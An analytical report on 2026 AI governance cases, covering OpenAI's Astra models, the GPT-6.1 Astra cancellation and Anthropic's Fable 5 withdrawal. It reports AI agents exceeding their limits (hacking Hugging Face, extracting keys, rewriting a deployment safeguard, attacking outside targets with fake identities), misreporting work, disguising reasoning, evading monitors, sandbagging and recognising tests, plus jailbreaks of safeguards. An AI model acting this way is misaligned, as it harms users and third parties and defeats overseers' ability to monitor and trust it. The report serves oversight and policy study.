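The law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage to property. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil suits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

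SB 53 thus lets a court decide what a developer's promise means. It does not set a capability threshold or a standard for clearing a model, and the developer may rewrite its framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending one line of its framework before the release. The law also does not require a developer to withhold a model while a complaint is pending, and GPT-5.3-Codex stayed on the market.

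The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, which left the allegation without a public ruling. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its duties under SB 53 and EU rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. This may make similar complaints harder to bring, because breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might no longer break the law. In August OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, though it had lobbied against the law the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted one expert who thought tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors.

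### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, five months after the dispute, OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion a week after it happened.

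A group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. They accused it of running the model "without reasonable controls or oversight" and said they intended to take decisive action.

The intrusion was the kind of harm that safeguards against misalignment are supposed to prevent, and it began inside the company, before one of the models was available to the public. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The intrusion does not prove the Midas Project right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different and weaker model. It also happened during testing, which may not count as the "large-scale internal deployment" in the disputed requirement.

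OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which leading models could execute code or reach the internet, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

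OpenAI's response was much stronger than its framework required. The framework commits the company to reviewing safeguards that seem not to be working, but it does not require it to pause training after an incident.

### Treating Astra as Critical

While OpenAI was tightening its controls, early tests of Astra produced a second warning sign. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of every task in which the model acted as an agent.

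Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

It is debatable whether the partial pause satisfied the framework, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. One defense is that these controls were the missing specification, so compliant work could continue. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model came near the Critical level, and on 18 August it was still planning that revision. It was therefore writing the standard for clearing Astra after Astra had triggered the rule, while under pressure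 to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had already pointed out that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical models.

### The evidence for the rating

By 1 September OpenAI had moved from being unable to rule out the Critical level to believing that Astra met it. The strongest evidence came from tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts gave the model a goal and standard research tools, and supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and developed a working attack in 29 hours. The version of the browser it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences, so the experts asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained unauthorised control of a well-defended operating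 system within 12 hours.

The scores on standard tests are harder to interpret. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the model remembered some of the flaws from its training. OpenAI then built another version of the test from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

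Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's own experts had reported success on one browser and one operating system, so the rating required some judgment about how far those two successes would generalise.

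Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which GPT-5.3-Codex had failed to solve in February, gave clearer support. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, compared with six for Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, a rise of 32 percentage points. It did less well in Irregular's separate tests of evading detection, where it succeeded 52% of the time on average. Evasion matters most against a target with active defenders.

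### The safeguards and OpenAI's figures

OpenAI had to guard against both people using Astra for cyberattacks and Astra attacking something without being asked. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts involving cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI built the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so training against the same attacker doesn't fully explain the result. OpenAI also ran the test without the filters that surround the model in normal use.

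Four outside companies attacked the full system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones, which it says it has addressed.

Much of the remaining protection came from access rules. In its ordinary form, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating that a flaw could be exploited. For organisations approved under the Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92%, because security teams need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced uses to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. An attacker may therefore gain more by taking over an approved account than by finding a jailbreak.

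For the second danger, OpenAI reported a test modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Sol went after off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. It also extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. Inside the company, a likely breach of a critical security boundary now alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of persuasion in one small setting, because an unresolved alarm counts against the model. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The monitor for customers can pause a task automatically, but it runs while the task is under way, so harm can occur before the pause. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

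The Safety Advisory Group recommended release, OpenAI's leadership agreed, and Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI says the work after Hugging Face and the extra safety checks delayed the launch by some weeks.

### How OpenAI handled doubt in the two cases

With both models, OpenAI treated the model as having a hacking ability that it could not rule out. In February, with GPT-5.3-Codex, it read its framework as requiring safeguards against a misaligned model only if there was evidence of long-range autonomy. In August, it put such safeguards on Astra before it had confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI had not abandoned its February reading, since the Astra system card attributes the requirement for internal safeguards to the model's cyber capabilities together with its "ability to act autonomously".

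OpenAI's incentives had also changed. In February the danger inside the company was hypothetical, and strict monitoring of internal use would have been expensive. By August its own agents had broken into another company, and several states were threatening action. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, who considered the pause a legitimate effort but thought the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment.

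Outsiders could challenge OpenAI more easily over GPT-5.3-Codex than over Astra, even though OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. The Midas Project could compare a specific promise with what OpenAI had done and take its complaint to an official who could sue. For Astra, the framework contained no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with, so a critic who thought them too weak would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken a rule.

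## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release cancelled over misalignment

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The new model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but less honest about its own actions and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI judged this by comparing the two models, so its judgement depends on how well GPT-6 Astra behaved.

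### GPT-6 Astra's alignment results

In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, OpenAI called the model its "most aligned". The claim rested largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI published these results in the system card:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Defied an automated reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
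| Tried to get round a barrier such as an access-denied error | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, when told when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI built the first two tests after finishing Astra's training, so it could not have trained the model on them. For the last one, OpenAI took real coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models and had Sol and Astra each redo the final step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged anything a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra also did better on honesty. Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra, and was about ten times as likely not to admit that a search tool was unavailable.

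Some of Astra's 34 serious flags involved the same kind of overreach that OpenAI later cited against GPT-6.1 Astra. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted emergency changes deployed from unreviewed code. Astra found a safeguard that blocked this, rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception, and tried to deploy.

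The UK AI Security Institute found more serious overreach in its own test. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, and in some cases its reasoning identified those replies as automated.

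Astra had never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's own test based on the Hugging Face intrusion. The publication Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that intrusion, as saying that such perfect scores suggested "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses particular misbehaviours and leaves their cause in place. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match its test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The institute's result gives Greenblatt's view some support, because much the same behaviour returned in an unfamiliar scenario. But Astra frequently suspected that the institute's scenario was a simulation, and the institute did not know how much that had affected its behaviour.

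The institute also ran an older set of tests, which Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had used on earlier models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In these tests, the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The institute saw no unprompted sabotage by Astra.

### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Models like Astra usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers check it for signs of bad intent. OpenAI relied heavily on this method after the Hugging Face intrusion. The method was less dependable with Astra, which often wrote little or no reasoning. According to Transformer, the UK institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour without writing out any reasoning. That was about ten times what Sol could manage.

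Astra could also control what its reasoning looked like. OpenAI tested this with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as using only lower-case letters. At moderate reasoning lengths, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about something else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and Astra then answered correctly. Innocent-looking reasoning from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it isn't hiding anything.

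Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its code, it almost never got past a specialised monitor that had the full record. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a model that does badly on purpose looks much like one that lacks the skill. Astra could underperform undetected when told to.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, arguing that the model's better behaviour mattered more than monitoring. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer objected that if Astra had not already reached that level, nobody knew what it was. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Pachocki on possible remedies, including reading a model's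 internal activity and getting it to write more. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" and thought there was no good substitute yet for monitoring written reasoning.

### Apollo's warning about test results

Apollo Research, which in 2025 had advised Anthropic against using an early version of Claude Opus 4, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs.

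Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction, because it had little time and because many of Astra's samples contained remarks that it was being tested. Such remarks appeared in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting.

The runs in which Astra's output mentioned being tested cannot explain the whole improvement. Suppose Astra recognised the labelling task as a test in half of the runs and behaved well in all of those only for that reason. The 17 bad runs would then all come from the other 5,000, a rate of 0.34%, which is still about a hundredth of Sol's. OpenAI did a similar check on its replayed coding tasks. When it excluded every case in which either model's output mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious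 flags.

Both calculations leave out the harder problem, which is recognition that Astra did not write down. Testers have less chance of noticing that a model has recognised a test when it writes down less of its reasoning. If Astra silently recognised nearly every test, its low scores might be poor evidence of how it behaves with customers. Under a rule that put the burden of persuasion on the developer, OpenAI would have needed evidence from outside such tests to overcome Apollo's doubt.

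### The decision of 28 September

The week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

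In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) first reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The model was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely.

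The first was honesty, since the model did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The second fault was closely related to the model's main improvement. Beaumont reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent is useful because it doesn't give up at the first error message, but it may also keep trying when the message is there to keep it out.

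News organisations described the decision differently. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and Beaumont that it was delaying it, while CBS News' headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, could mean either. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, noted that the model might still be released later. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, and on 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to that model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it.

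### A comparison, a threshold or a judgement

Jain said that the model had regressed and, in the statement Beaumont quotes, that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no such bar for honesty or for staying within a user's authorisation, as its thresholds all concern dangerous capabilities. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that could block a model from wider use inside the company, but it described them without giving a pass mark.

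Most likely, the comparison prompted concern, and the decision to cancel the release rested on a judgement. A decline alone does not seem to have been enough to stop a release, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

The framework may have mattered indirectly. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, and it regarded the model's own alignment as the main safeguard against misaligned behaviour. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking, a decline in alignment would also have weakened the argument for releasing it under the framework. But Jain's reported reasons were about the model's behaviour and did not mention a hacking rating.

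It is also unclear who decided to cancel the release. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome. The framework did not require the company to send a model to the Safety Advisory Group merely because it was less honest than the last one.

Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disliked how OpenAI made it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the company's willingness to stop, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how it had decided. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable limits set by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought it odd that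 anyone would debate withholding it. Baronchelli added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Without the scores, other developers can't tell how large a decline OpenAI considered too large, and critics can't hold OpenAI to the same standard next time.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the two faults

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The new Astra was also the first model released to the public that OpenAI had rated High for AI self-improvement.

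Barez had argued in September that a convincing fix would need evidence that the improvement held beyond the tests that had revealed the problem.

OpenAI tested for one form of the honesty fault, which it calls "blocker deception" and covers in a section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A blocker is an obstacle that stops a model from finishing its work. The test also appears in an earlier OpenAI system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October. In a summary relayed by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that, overall, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

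The summary, set beside the earlier results for GPT-6 Astra, shows how alignment changed over two releases:

| | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when working as an agent | Better | Similar |
| Honesty about its work | Better | More likely to omit known obstacles |
| Signs that it recognises tests | More | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it | Better at it in some tests |
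| Resistance to jailbreaks | Better | Worse, so OpenAI adjusted when it refuses |

OpenAI seems to have largely fixed the authorisation fault, as far as its tests of agents can show. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in that kind of work. OpenAI does not seem to have fixed the honesty fault as fully. Leaving out an obstacle is not quite the same as lying about an action, but either can make a user wrongly believe that the work is finished. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. The second decline may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have thought it less dangerous.

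A comparison with GPT-6 Astra also cannot show whether OpenAI removed the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults or only trained the new model to do well in similar tests. The second explanation is harder to rule out for a model that recognises tests more often than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because tests become more misleading and tasks more demanding as models improve. His claim about tests follows from Apollo's warning. If a newer model recognises more tests, it needs better scores than its predecessor to provide the same assurance.

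Outside tests come closest to the evidence Barez asked for. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz discusses the institute's findings under the heading "Misaligned!".

### Decline from the previous model as a trigger

OpenAI had no agreed scale for misalignment in September, but it could still see that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model before it. The main practical advantage of a comparative trigger is that nobody has to decide how often a model may mislead its users before it becomes unacceptable. Developers also deliberately choose difficult cases for their tests, so a failure rate of 19% does not mean that customers will see failures 19% of the time. The difference between two models is still informative if both are tested on the same cases.

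Test recognition usually weakens such a trigger less than it weakens the case for clearing a model. If recognising a test makes a model behave better, and the newer model recognises more tests, the comparison favours the newer model. A decline in behaviour that still shows up is therefore probably real, and can be enough to stop a release. Finding no decline is much weaker evidence and may not be enough to clear the model, because better recognition could be hiding a decline.

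A trigger that compares a new model with its predecessor is too lenient when the predecessor behaved badly. Sol tried to get round barriers in 64% of runs, so a successor that did so in 50% would have counted as an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was compared with a much better-behaved model. If OpenAI had finished Astra in August and compared it with Sol, it might have passed.

Small declines can also add up. Suppose a rule allows each new model's rate of misaligned outcomes in simulated office work to be up to a fifth higher than the previous model's. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 3.4%, the rate could reach 8.5% after five releases and 21% after ten, which is worse than Sol's 18.8%, without triggering the rule. Models may already be getting harder to monitor in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

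A stricter rule that allowed no decline could be triggered by chance variation alone. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags in more than 54,000 replayed tasks. If its successor received 41, the rate would have risen by a fifth, but that difference could easily be luck. The count would have to reach about 53 before luck became an unlikely explanation. Because the worst behaviour is rare, even a very large test can miss a substantial increase in it.

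Developers could prevent the gradual slide by comparing each new model with the best earlier one instead of the most recent. They would also need to rerun the older model whenever they change a test, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra when it updated some of its alignment tests in September. A low starting point instead requires a fixed limit on the most serious behaviour, regardless of how badly the previous model did.

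## Claude Fable 5: a government withdrawal and a dispute over whether the finding counted

A few months before OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the US government made a similar decision for another developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. The warning sign was a jailbreak. Officials saw it as a failed safeguard on a model with advanced hacking ability, but Anthropic thought the finding was trivial because weaker models could do the same things. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model was withdrawn.

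### The release and the shutdown

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the heavily protected public version. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. These are the main events, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*:

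| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts down both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

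Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic as well as a cloud provider. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government had asked for its opinion. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

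The two sides describe 12 June differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. Politico's sources said Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic disputed the finding before the government issued a formal order.

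That order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. But the company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

### The export-control order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would require. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including Russia and China. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The order went much further than the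 first provision, since it applied to people of every nationality who were neither US citizens nor lawful residents.

Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Exempting Americans did not fit the concern behind the order very well, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

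It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce would probably reply that a competitor could copy some of Fable 5's abilities by training its own model on enough of those answers. Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch, since the rules do not treat sharing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the code. Alan Rozenshtein, in Lawfare, was more willing to accept the order's legal basis and called the framework at least "facially plausible". The order probably had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

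A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, the White House issued an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order instead envisages giving the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release. It gives national security and cybersecurity officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models to include. It also sets up a clearinghouse where government agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

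This amounted to a presumption of release with voluntary testing. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody had objected. Commerce then ended the presumption for Anthropic without saying what would end it for other companies.

An official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Spencer Fane similarly argues that the threat of criminal penalties makes the voluntary system coercive in practice. It notes that, after a government request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

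### What the jailbreak produced

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

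Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. It also argued that the jailbreak had not reached the behaviour its safeguards were mainly meant to stop. The classifiers that screen Fable 5's requests and answers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and Anthropic had made this safety margin larger than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique had only obtained answers to requests within that margin.

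The exploit code does not fit that description very well. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. In it, Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk and exploit development as high-risk, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By these categories, the safeguards should probably have stopped the demonstration, even though it gave an attacker no new ability. Anthropic's statement on 12 June had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

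### Why officials were worried anyway

Officials could accept what Anthropic said about the weaker models and still worry, because a jailbreak of those models would unlock much less dangerous abilities. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5 from doing the same for the public. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

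The strength of this argument depends on whether a technique that works for an easy request would also work for a dangerous one. Anthropic said this technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the administration emphasised that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That was a good reason to investigate quickly, but it did not show that the technique could enable serious attacks. CNAS still considered the severity unresolved two weeks after the shutdown.

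A jailbreak alone cannot have triggered the withdrawal. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's model card that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. In April the institute had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that model was still on the market in June. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise thought that demanding perfect safeguards might be incompatible with having useful advanced models at all.

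Anthropic's response to the finding may have mattered as much as the finding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and "moved to fix or pause access". Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about national security.

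### What outside experts thought

Security experts who spoke publicly mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified. She had read the report, which Anthropic provided, and said the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

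Their support is good evidence that the demonstrated behaviour was ordinary defensive work, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, which was the officials' main worry. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress was concerned that the order would discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. A list attached to the letter named the organisations that could use the model without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. This order made some sense because Mythos 5 relies mainly on restricting who can use it, so a way around Fable 5's classifiers was little reason to keep it from vetted organisations.

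For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

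The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it is good evidence that Anthropic fixed that problem but weak evidence about other jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provided broader evidence by testing both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the same department imposed the controls, tested the fix and lifted the controls.

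Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- quick notification of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

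According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three broader promises: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It did not define either condition, and it gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

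The safeguards held up in at least one later independent test. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) on 29 July. It had tried to jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, but FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. A model that passes one test can still fail another. Days later, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote an article noting that a universal jailbreak had made Sol help with cyberattacks.

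### Refuted, fixed or both

Anthropic disputed the finding by comparing the model with weaker ones, a refutation of the result's importance but not its accuracy. It also fixed the problem with a new classifier and added some containment by promising to share information and allow more testing.

Commerce seems to have accepted the fix but not the refutation. Sacks had said that Anthropic must fix the jailbreak before Fable 5 could return, and Lutnick tied the lifting of controls to Anthropic's promises. CAISI's reported view that the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong supports the refutation. If that view is right, the jailbreak revealed only a minor weakness, and users now have more requests blocked for a small gain in security.

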